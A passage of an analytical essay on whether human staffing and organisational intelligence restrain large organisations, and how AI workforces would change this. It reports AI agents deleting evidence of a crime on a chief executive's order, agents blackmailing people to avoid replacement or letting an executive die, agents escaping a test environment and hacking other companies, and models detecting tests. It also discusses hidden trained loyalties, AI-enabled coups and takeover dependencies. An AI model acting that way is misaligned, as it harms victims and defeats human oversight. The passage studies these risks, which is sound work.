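The Soviet biological weapons programme is a harder test. The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning such weapons in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme behind a network of seemingly civilian institutes. Estimates of its staff range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000. Western governments were suspicious, especially after anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. No senior insider told the West about the programme until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

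With 30,000 people and Grimes's lowest leak rate, the chance of keeping such a secret for 15 years is about 18%. With 60,000 it is about 4%. Success was therefore unlikely but possible, and many staff knew only their own part of the work. Even this supposedly generous rate may be too high for a police state that watches its scientists and controls the press.

His model also assumes that one leak is enough to end a conspiracy, which the Soviet case contradicts. After Pasechnik defected, the British and American governments raised the matter with Moscow privately, but work continued into the early 1990s. Even in Grimes's own cases, the leak came after years of harm. Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors before the scandal became public, and the men in the Tuskegee study had gone without penicillin for a generation. A leak can prevent a catastrophe only if it comes before the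 harm and reaches somebody able and willing to act.

### When the victims would include the staff

Self-preservation has seldom been tested, because almost no large organisation has tried to destroy the people who run it. Nazi Germany came close in its last weeks. On 19 March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of Germany's own transport, industry and supplies, an order later called the Nero Decree. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, worked against it, and many officials and commanders did not carry it out. Speer exaggerated his part after the war, and disobedience had become safer because the regime was collapsing. Even so, a state that had found plenty of people to murder strangers, as at Józefów, could not find enough to destroy what their own families needed to live.

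Small, isolated groups can overcome even their members' desire to survive. In November 1978 more than 900 members of the Peoples Temple, an American religious movement, died at its settlement in Guyana after their leader, Jim Jones, ordered them to take cyanide. About a third were children, and armed guards surrounded the adults, which means many of the deaths were murders. A government or multinational company would find it far harder to fill thousands of posts with people prepared to die.

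Nuclear forces are a more serious exception. Missile crews train to launch weapons in a war that would probably kill them and their families, and deterrence works only if enemies believe the crews would launch. Each crew only has to respond to an attack that seems to be on its way already, not decide to end the world, and by then refusing to launch no longer looks like a way to survive.

An organisation's dependence on living people is a firmer limit in one respect, because it does not rely on anyone's courage. A company cannot survive the death of all its workers and customers, but it can survive losing a great many of them. The East India Company governed Bengal and needed its taxpayers, yet it let a large share of them starve in the famine of 1770. Warren Hastings, who became the company's governor there, reported that at least a third of the inhabitants had died, and that the company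 nevertheless collected more revenue in 1771 than in 1768. Historians have questioned his estimate, but few doubt that millions died.

Self-preservation and dependence strongly restrain deliberate extinction but only very weakly restrain atrocity, since most atrocities leave the perpetrators alive and their organisation operating. Conscience is also a weak restraint on atrocity. It would presumably be stronger if the order were to kill everybody, but so would the wish to stay alive, so it is hard to say what conscience would add. Leaks can hamper any large, slow and secret project, but not a small team or a government that kills openly.

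The need for human staff partly explains why large organisations have not destroyed the world. An organisation that set out to exterminate humanity would have great difficulty finding the staff. But hardly any organisation has wanted to try, so the absence of attempts is only weak evidence that the staff would have stopped one. Such an organisation would also need fewer people if AI systems did the work.

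### Danger that nobody intends

Self-preservation restrains people best when they can see death coming and can avoid it by refusing. Neither condition holds well for employees of AI companies. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand of them published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that AI development might soon accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. One copy lists 1,171 names, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 a few days later. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, a week before the statement, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies.

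The signatories' only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to slow AI development deliberately. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that these tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. The signatories did not promise in the statement to stop work or threaten to resign.

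Senior leaders signed too, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories described competition as the obstacle, because it puts every company and country under pressure not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the world was in a deadly race and that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. Unlike Arkhipov, who could hope to save his own life by arguing with his captain, an engineer who resigns from an AI company is in nearly as much danger as before, because colleagues and rivals will carry on with the work.

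An earlier letter was closer to a refusal on grounds of conscience. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that nearly a thousand employees urged the two companies to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take the deal Anthropic had turned down, so a company that refuses can be replaced, just as an employee can.

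Some things did change after the July statement. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that the world might at some point need to slow AI advancement (the AI commentator Zvi reprinted its words in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to slow the improvement of their models. In November he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* adds that the company set itself a trial 14-day waiting period before a newly trained model could help with research on the next one's capabilities.

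It is unclear how much of this the statement caused. The hacking incident had also alarmed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Axios, he said it had forced the company to pause its model training. Amodei had signed the statement himself, so his staff did not need to persuade him.

The race continued, and in November Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out, as Zvi noted in *AI #195*. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but Zvi judged in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they had only partly kept this promise. Amodei still considered a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

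*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests on its Astra model. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether it was safe, but OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez's explanation is that no company wants to slow down first, because every week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers.

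Amodei has come to a similar view of voluntary restraint. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance among companies. He runs one of these companies and wants it to go more slowly, but he does not expect the people inside them to be enough to restrain them.

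## Would dependence on humans restrain AI systems?

Human staffing partly explains why no organisation has destroyed the world. This explanation can defend the case for existential risk from AI only if AI systems lack human staffing. Whether they do depends on who is in charge. An AI system might act for itself, against the wishes of the people who built it. A company or government might replace its staff with AI systems and keep operating, with a few people still formally at the top. Or a small group of people might use a large AI workforce to seize power. The four restraints that human staff provide work differently in each case.

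| Restraint | AI system acting for itself | Organisation with AI staff | Small group with AI workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscience | Only what training produces | That of the people at the top, plus training | The group's own, plus training |
| Self-preservation | The system needs computers and power, not a living humanity | Restrains the people at the top if they see the danger and can still act | Restrains extinction, but not permanent rule |
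| Leaks | People who monitor the system may notice | Few people know, though an AI system might report | Few people know, though an AI system might report |
| Need for living people | Strong today, for chips, power and repairs | Weakens as machines replace workers and customers | Weakens as machines replace soldiers and officials |

### A workforce that cannot say no

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse to help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue that once AI systems can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, a leader could use obedient systems to replace people who might refuse. The leader need not automate the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while other units stayed out of the way.

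A head of state could do this openly, by deploying AI systems that obey only him. Somebody with access to the training process could instead give AI systems a loyalty that stays hidden while the armed forces adopt them. The leaders of an AI company could also keep its most capable systems for themselves and use them as a huge staff of strategists and hackers that no opponent could match.

This danger comes from AI systems that do what they are told, so making AI more obedient could make it worse. The systems need no goals of their own. However, a plotter who gets rid of human staff also loses the people who could have checked that the AI systems were still loyal, which could make it easier for a misaligned system to take power for itself.

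### Do AI systems refuse?

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) compared how people and AI systems respond to dishonest orders in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In their task, someone sees the result of a die roll and earns more money for reporting a higher number. They asked 390 people to write instructions for an agent that would report for them. Another 975 people acted as agents and could earn a bonus by following the instructions. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, also received instructions.

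When told to cheat as much as possible, 42% of the human agents complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. These figures come from a press release with the same title by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. In another task, agents reported somebody's earnings for a tax that went to the Red Cross. When asked to cheat fully, 26% of people complied, compared with 61% for GPT-4. The wording of the instructions does not explain the gap, because GPT-4 also complied with instructions meant for people, and many people refused instructions meant for machines.

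Köbis and colleagues think that cheating is morally uncomfortable for people, because they have to see themselves as dishonest, but not for machines. But the human agents lost only a small bonus by refusing, so the experiment is weak evidence about people who might lose a career or their freedom.

The researchers also tried adding reminders. Three of the four models they tested still complied in most runs after a general appeal to fairness and integrity. The most effective reminder was a flat ban on misreporting at the end of the user's message, but this offers little protection against a corrupt leader, because the leader writes that message.

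Delegating to machines may also make the person giving the orders more willing to cheat. When people reported their own die rolls, 95% were honest, but only about 15% chose full accuracy when they had to set a machine's dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The vagueness of the dial seems to matter more than the use of a machine. In the die-roll task, people who had to put their orders into words did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked other people to. In the tax task, they intended machines to declare 83% of their income and people to declare 85%.

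A newer experiment involves a more serious crime. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told AI agents to monitor messages at a fictional bank, protect its profits and obey its chief executive. In the messages, a whistleblower finds evidence of fraud, asks to see the chief executive, and later writes that he is stuck and bleeding in the basement. The chief executive then tells the agent that he has dealt with the whistleblower permanently, and orders it to delete the man's messages.

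Rivasseau ran this scenario ten times on each of 16 models in January 2026. The agents deleted the evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Four models never deleted it, and the other 12 did in at least half their runs. GPT-4.1 complied every time, but GPT-5.2, a later model from the same company, tried to get help for the man every time.

This was one invented scenario, and some models may have recognised it as a test. There were also only ten runs per model, and a model that complied a quarter of the time would still have about a 6% chance of refusing in all ten.

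An AI agent's place in a hierarchy may also affect whether it complies with a request. According to *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), agents in a lower-status role were more likely to comply with unsafe requests than agents in a higher-status role, a pattern also seen in people. Some of the requests were as mild as asking for a dirty joke, so the finding is weak evidence about whether agents would help with mass murder. It is still relevant because an AI workforce would usually be in the lower-status role.

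### Can training replace conscience?

The contrast between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 suggests that an AI system's willingness to take part in a crime is not fixed. Developers can train models to refuse, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want them to do so for requests to help with coups.

Models already refuse some requests of this kind. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 models requests from users who wanted to gain power by taking it from someone else. On average, the models refused 13.8% of the time when the loser would be an individual and 41.3% when it would be a society. They refused more often when the user claimed to be an AI agent.

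These rates are hard to judge because many legitimate ambitions take power from somebody. For example, a worker may want a promotion that displaces a manager. The requests were for advice, which is very different from an order to arrest a parliament, and they named no violent or illegal means. The researchers also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which might have changed some answers.

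The range of refusal rates across models is more worrying than the average, because a plotter needs only one model that is capable enough and will comply. Across all types of request, including some that shifted no power, the most compliant model refused 1.3% of requests and the least compliant refused 35.2%.

The plotter can also privately give a model the same order thousands of times and retrain it until it stops refusing, which no general can do with his officers. The US Air Force learned of Major Hering's doubts about launch orders only because he voiced them. Trained refusal therefore offers the least protection against the people who control the training. It is also easy to remove from models whose developers publish their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

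Trained refusal can also protect the wrong people. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested how models respond to users, such as a journalist under authoritarian censorship, who want to get round rules that are unjust, absurd or imposed by an illegitimate authority. The models refused 75.4% of these requests, often after recognising what was wrong with the rule. A conscientious official might refuse to help a usurper and then help people to resist him, but a model that refused to do either would favour whoever had already taken power.

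### Self-preservation and leaks

An AI worker has no body, so it has no personal reason to disobey an order that would kill everybody. An AI system acting for itself might want to keep running, but people would be useful to it only as long as they maintained its computers. Trying to survive could even bring it into conflict with people. In a 2025 Anthropic study on which Rivasseau based his scenario, some AI agents used blackmail to avoid being replaced. In a version that the researchers called highly improbable, agents often let an executive die in a locked room by failing to report the emergency.

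If an automated organisation destroyed the world, the people at the top would still die along with everybody else. Their wish to survive can restrain them if they see the danger coming and still have the power to stop it. It gives much less protection against a small group that wants to rule permanently, because the rulers would survive.

In Grimes's model, a leak is far less likely when fewer people know the secret. If AI systems did most of the work, a plan that once needed thousands of people might need only ten.

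AI workers could raise the alarm themselves, as GPT-5.2 tried to do. But Rivasseau's agents tried to get help in only 16 of the 55 runs in which they kept the evidence, and GPT-5.2 accounted for ten of those 16.

Adding AI workers may not increase the risk of a leak as much as adding people does. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 1% chance of reporting a crime and decide independently. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.99^1000, which is more than 99.99%. Now suppose 1,000 copies of an AI model all behave alike, and there is a 1% chance that the model is one that reports crimes. The chance of a report is still 1%, however many copies there are. Real copies fall between these two cases. Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the models Rivasseau tested, deleted the evidence in five of ten identical runs and refused in the other five.

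For now, an AI workforce might be worse at keeping secrets than a human one. In one case study in *Agents of Chaos* (2026), people who did not own the AI agents asked them to run commands, transfer data and retrieve private emails, and the agents complied with most requests. An outsider could learn about a plot by asking such agents. A plotter would have to solve this problem first, but ordinary businesses also want to solve it.

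### Companies without people

The remaining restraint is that organisations need living workers, customers and taxpayers. The blogger Scott Alexander (2016) imagined in *Ascended Economy?* how companies might stop needing them.

He starts with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to help humanity, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A mother buys one of the cars to take her child to soccer practice. The company then replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, and each change increases profits. Next, an automated investment fund buys the company, which now makes batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other automated companies. If this happened everywhere, the economy could grow for centuries without serving anybody.

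Alexander saw a problem with this picture, because companies begin by selling to people, or to other companies that sell to people, and every chain of ownership should lead back to a human investor. He therefore expected humans to remain the "stockholders of last resort", and thought that only an accident could cut them out. For example, a company that trades mining robots for steel and another that trades steel for mining robots could sustain each other with no other customers. Small errors could also build up along a chain. If a hundred layers of companies stood between people and a mine, and each had a slightly different goal from the one before, the mine might end up serving a purpose that no person would recognise.

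Human ownership would not necessarily protect the owners. Alexander pointed out that an automated company whose goal is to maximise shareholder value might kill its shareholders, because the goal does not require them to be alive. Grace's example of a company that never gains from killing its customers is reassuring only if the customers are human.

Alexander did not expect this future. He thought a superintelligence would probably emerge from a laboratory before anybody had time to build a whole economy around AI.

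### Governments that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need people to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this may matter even more. About 60% of US national income pays for labour, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Governments need taxes, soldiers and widespread voluntary obedience, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces.

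As AI systems take over people's work, institutions would have less reason to serve people. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less need for a healthy and educated population. A government with automated police can suppress protests that human officers might have refused to break up.

Efforts to fix one part of the problem could make another part worse. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on it just as it stops depending on them. Meanwhile, AI companies can spend their profits lobbying for laws that let them expand further.

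All of this could happen even if no AI system wanted power. In the milder version, people stay rich but lose their influence over the economy and the government. In the worst version, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can no longer afford to live.

Kulveit and colleagues find a partial precedent in "rentier states", whose governments rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. These governments have less reason to listen to their people. Researchers dispute how far oil causes this. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found that greater reliance on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The Gulf monarchies allow their citizens little political say, but share a good deal of the wealth with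 them.

Being needed does not guarantee decent treatment either. Plantation owners in the Americas depended on enslaved people's labour, which gave them a reason to keep enough of those people alive but not to free them. Still, no society has yet lost this protection altogether. Even rentier states need soldiers, officials and workers, many of them foreigners, so they are not evidence of what a government would do if it needed nobody.

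*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they all assume AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose influence. This assumption is open to doubt because mass unemployment or political upheaval could disrupt the investment and supply chains that AI progress depends on. Either could also bring in governments that restrict AI while people still have enough power to demand restrictions.

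### Would owners give up control?

A common objection to these scenarios is that powerful people want to stay powerful. Shareholders, directors and heads of government could let AI systems make every daily decision while keeping the right to replace the systems and spend the profits. They could also ask AI advisers whether a new arrangement would make them lose control. If the advice were honest, they would vote away their power only by making an enormous mistake.

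Some defenders of the gradual scenario reply that such caution could be a disadvantage when groups compete. Suppose that two rival groups each ask an AI system to make them as powerful as possible, but one insists that humans must stay in charge. The group without this condition has more options, so it may win, but its human members may no longer control it. This will not happen if the condition barely weakens the group that imposes it, or if that group can survive despite being weaker.

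Defenders also doubt that leaders are as free as the objection assumes. A chief executive has to pursue growth and a prime minister has to serve the state, or they will be replaced. Leaders may feel in control while they hand more and more decisions to machines. They can get honest advice only if their advisers are not misaligned.

The objection is more convincing about the owners than about everybody else. If it is right and a few people keep firm control of the machines, they would no longer need the work, taxes or obedience of everybody else, and most people own very little. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn about an outcome close to this.

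### What AI still needs from people

AI systems cannot yet do without people. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, let a version of Anthropic's model Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In about a month, Claude lost money, sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist. By the end of that year, newer models with better tools had stopped most of the losses, although staff could still talk the agent into foolish deals. People stocked the shelves throughout. Models have improved a lot since then, so poor business judgement will probably stop being an obstacle sooner than the need for people to do physical work.

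The law is a weaker barrier than it seems. Delaware, where many large US companies register, requires every corporate director to be a human being, and Britain requires each company to have at least one human director. But the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that software could control an American limited liability company, a more flexible kind of firm. The founder would sign an agreement that the company will do whatever the software decides, and then leave. State laws usually dissolve a company that has no members, but Bayern thinks a carefully worded agreement could avoid this. Other lawyers doubt that the courts would allow it. In any case, an AI system with money could pay a person to sign the papers.

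Hardware is a much stronger restraint. Most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese company TSMC, which has more than 80,000 employees. TSMC relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, using parts from thousands of suppliers. People also run the mines, power stations and electricity grids, so an AI system that killed everybody today would soon lose its power supply.

Even with power, an AI system's computers would wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected failures interrupted the work 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions with little human help, so a data centre can work around broken parts for a while, but it cannot make new ones.

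An AI system acting for itself therefore has good reason to keep some people alive for now, but not all eight billion. It also does not need their consent. It could pay workers, gain control of a government that employs them, or deceive them about whom they were working for, since a technician at a chip plant does not know who will eventually use the chips.

This dependence would end only when machines could do every job in the chain, including building and repairing machines. AI systems that did all the world's office work would still need robots to mine ore, run power stations and make chips, in large enough numbers to replace the people who do these jobs now. Companies have commercial reasons to build such robots, so an AI system could wait for them. A small group of people that wanted to rule would not have to wait as long. It would need only enough machines under its control to defeat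 its opponents, because everyone else would still have to work to eat.

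## How intelligent is a large organisation?

Human staff would get in the way of an organisation that tried to destroy humanity, however clever it was. Another possible reason large organisations have not destroyed the world is that they are not clever enough to take control of the future. Many of them can do things that no single person can, so whether this explanation holds depends on which tasks they do better than people, and by how much.

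### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system across many general areas. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and much better at thinking, so it can solve problems that people cannot, just as people can solve problems that other animals cannot.

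AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, says corporations most closely resemble the collective form of superintelligence. A company can design every part of a smartphone, or sell coffee in thousands of places at once, because these jobs split into pieces that individual people can handle. It is still not a collective superintelligence, because Bostrom reserved that term for hypothetical systems much more powerful than any present-day group.

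Adding people does not give a company superhuman speed or quality of thought. However many programmers it hires, they will never write an operating system in a minute. AISafety.info also argues that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can test this, and Einstein had help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, who showed him much of the mathematics he needed. But Grossmann was not an average mathematician, so the example still suggests that for some problems, the ability of a group's members matters more than the size of the group.

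These limits may not be permanent. According to *Superintelligence 5*, Grace's 2014 notes for a reading group on the book, Bostrom thought each form of superintelligence could eventually create the others. For example, a company that cannot think faster than a person could still build a machine that can.

### Aircraft and Go

Arbital distinguishes tasks that many people can work on in parallel from tasks that they cannot. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because one team can work on the wings while another works on the engines. But in 2010, a company the size of Microsoft would not have played the board game Go much better than the best player on its staff, and it would have lost to the world champion.

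According to Arbital, business strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design. On this view, a company is usually a worse strategist than its smartest employee, and often worse than its chief executive. This is a judgement rather than a measured result, and people may be able to divide up more of the work behind a strategy than it implies. During the Second World War, thousands of people at Bletchley Park in England decoded German messages and gave Allied commanders information that no general could have gathered alone, though the commanders still had to decide how to use it.

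A 1999 chess game compared a crowd with an individual more directly. Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated player in the world, played over the internet against anybody who wanted to join in. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part and chose their moves by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game.

The crowd played far better than its average member could have, largely thanks to Irina Krush, the 15-year-old US women's champion. She was one of four young experts the organisers had recruited to suggest moves. She combined the best analysis from the online forum into a single record of possible continuations, and grandmasters began sending her their ideas. The voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th.

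They also followed it on the 54th move, which lost the game. Another of the four experts, Étienne Bacrot, had recommended a move that later computer analysis found would have drawn.

Kasparov's game was not a clean experiment, because the crowd used chess programs and he read its forum. But later games had similar results. *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, beat around 70,000 people in 2024. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, could only draw against a crowd of more than 143,000 with five coaches. On the fifth move of that game, the crowd avoided, by only 700 votes, a blunder that would have cost it a piece, according to *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players*.

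These crowds played about as well as a very strong grandmaster, and none of them beat the champion. A company would probably hire a champion rather than hold a vote, and would then play about as well as that champion.

### The best of many ideas

If a task cannot be divided, a group can still ask all its members for an idea and use the best one. A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose that the quality of one person's idea follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. About two-thirds of ideas then fall between 80 and 120. If *n* people each suggest an idea independently and the group always picks the best, its expected quality is

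100 + 20*m*ₙ,

where *m*ₙ is the average highest value among *n* draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This is 0.56 for two people, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand.

However, people's ideas are not independent. Colleagues often have the same training and blind spots, so when one misses something, the others tend to miss it too. If the correlation between any two people's ideas is *r*, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − *r*), because the part that the ideas share cannot help the group choose between them. The table gives the expected quality of the best idea with and without this correlation.

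| People asked | Independent ideas | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 |
| 10 | 131 | 122 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |
| 8 billion | 228 | 191 |

A thousand people with independent ideas reach 165, a score one person would reach only about once in 1,700 attempts. But the returns diminish quickly, since going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points and the next 900 people add only 15.

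The model also assumes that somebody can tell which idea is best. In practice a manager has to judge the ideas before anyone tries them, and will sometimes choose a worse one, as the voters did on Kasparov's 54th move. Suppose that the manager's estimates of quality contain random errors with a standard deviation of *s*. If *d* = 20√(1 − *r*) is the spread of the part of quality that differs between people, the expected gain becomes

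*m*ₙ*d*² / √(*d*² + *s*²).

With *s* = 20 and a correlation of 0.5, the best choice from a thousand people has an expected quality of about 126. One person working alone would do at least that well about once in 11 attempts.

In 2016 the AI system AlphaGo played a Go match against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert commentators at first took its 37th move in one game for a mistake, but it turned out to be one of the most important moves of that game. A company of Go players would probably have rejected the move if an employee had suggested it.

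Judging an idea is often easier than having one. A company can test drugs on patients or wings in a wind tunnel, so it does not need a genius to tell which works best. A plan to take over a country is much harder to test, because a failed attempt warns everyone else.

The numbers are only illustrative, because nobody knows how much better an idea of quality 165 is in practice than one of quality 135. The model also leaves out that groups are good at improving their members' ideas. A design that a hundred people have worked on may be better than anything one of them could have suggested at the start.

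### Doing more without reacting faster

Adding people increases an organisation's throughput, the amount of work it finishes in a given time. It does much less to reduce latency, the time it takes to finish any one piece of work. A large insurer can settle thousands of claims a day while each customer waits a month for an answer.

Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, worked out in 1967 how far dividing a task can speed it up. His formula applies to workers as well as processors. If a fraction *p* of a task can be divided equally among *n* workers, and the rest has to be done in sequence, the task goes faster by a factor of

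1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*n*].

When 90% of a task can be divided among workers, ten workers finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, a hundred 9.2 times as fast, and a thousand 9.9 times as fast. Adding more workers can never make it more than ten times as fast, because the remaining 10% still takes the same amount of time.

Real organisations often do worse than Amdahl's law predicts, because workers have to talk to one another. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of an IBM operating system, concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. But Amdahl's law describes a task of fixed size, and a company that doubles its staff usually takes on more work instead of trying to do the same work in half the time.

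A company can reduce its reaction time by thinking ahead. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of somebody stealing chewing gum from Target, an American chain of shops. An employee can respond at once, but no faster than anyone else. The company has already contributed its intelligence by spending months or years developing procedures that put the right employee in the right place. Planning ahead works well for foreseeable problems such as shoplifting, but not for surprises.

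Companies are easier to control because they react slowly, which sometimes gives a government time to pass a law before they find a way around it. But governments are slow too, so they do not always have this advantage.

### Mistakes that outsiders can see

Arbital also holds corporations to a stricter standard, efficiency. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be wrong. The usual example is the stock market, where prices are often wrong but hardly anybody can reliably say in advance whether a large company's shares are priced too high or too low. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a better way for it to achieve its goals than the one it has chosen. A modern chess program comes close to this when playing chess, relative to an ordinary player.

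Organisations fail the epistemic test when their errors have a pattern. Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl (2002) compared the forecast and actual costs of 258 large transport projects. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28%. Anyone who knew this could have improved on the official estimates by raising them. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues suspected that many planners had deliberately understated costs to win approval, so some of the errors may come from conflicting interests rather than a lack of intelligence.

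Companies fail the instrumental test too. A company's share price often rises when it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that investors had already seen a better course. Companies could improve their forecasts with internal prediction markets, in which employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. Arbital notes that extremely few use them, perhaps because the results embarrass overconfident managers. It adds that nobody knows an equivalent method for combining many people's strategies into one better than any of them could think of.

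An organisation can fail this standard and still be dangerous. Humans are not efficient either, and they still decide the fate of most other large animals. An army whose generals make obvious mistakes can destroy a city. Because organisations are not efficient, their opponents have a chance to outthink them, but may not succeed.

### Are some groups smarter than their members?

Psychologists have tried to measure the collective intelligence of small groups. Anita Woolley and colleagues (2010) gave groups of two to five people a range of tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. The 699 participants also took individual intelligence tests. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and a single factor explained more than 40% of the variation in their scores. That factor correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that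 of the smartest member (0.19). Groups did better if their members took turns speaking and were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes.

Other researchers challenged this. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people and found that individual intelligence accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and doubted that there was a general factor at all. A larger analysis by Christoph Riedl and colleagues (2021) covered 1,356 groups. It supported the original finding and showed that how a group worked together mattered more than its members' skills. Woolley co-wrote it, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

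If Woolley is right, a company could become more intelligent by organising its people better, without hiring cleverer ones. It would gain less from this if Bates and Gupta are right. But the groups in these studies were tiny and worked together for only a few hours, and the researchers compared them with one another, not with the best individuals in the world, so we can infer little from the results about a company with 100,000 employees.

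### Do organisations make themselves smarter?

Much of the fear of AI concerns an intelligence explosion, in which a system keeps improving itself. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that organisations already do this. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation. A company can hire analysts, buy more computing power and pay for AI research, all of which make it better at reaching its goals.

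The post responds to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI risk and did not think organisations were superintelligent. He pointed out that they are less versatile than people, since an oil company is bad at composing music, and that their members' brains can be no bigger than a skull allows. The post replies that music is irrelevant to an oil company's goals, and that a company's computers can fill warehouses.

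Arbital takes the opposite view. Almost all of a company's intelligence is in its employees' heads, and the company cannot redesign their brains. When it tries to improve how it thinks, it often ends up with more rules and bureaucracy.

Both are partly right. Organisations have become better at using the brains they have, through inventions such as bookkeeping, the assembly line and the computer, but the improvement has been slow. Output per hour worked in American business has grown by about 2% a year since the Second World War, which doubles it about every 35 years. A reader of the LessWrong post objected that organisations suffer from severe diminishing returns, and the reply was that they rule the world anyway.

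The lifespans of companies are also evidence against runaway self-improvement. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009, and found a typical half-life of about ten years in every sector and a death rate that did not depend on a company's age. At that rate, about 3% of companies last 50 years and one in a thousand lasts a century. If companies steadily became more intelligent and used that intelligence to protect themselves, old companies should die less often than young ones.

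This finding is good evidence that companies rarely build up a lasting lead, but weaker evidence about how intelligent they are. A company can disappear because another buys it, and its people and knowledge may then continue under a different name. Companies might also be improving quickly but at the same pace as their competitors, in which case none would become less likely to disappear. The finding also does not cover governments, many of which have lasted for centuries.

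### Power without individual genius

Grace doubts that intelligence is what makes people powerful. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob's advantage comes from discoveries other people made and shared, and from systems such as banks and the internet that let huge numbers of people work together.

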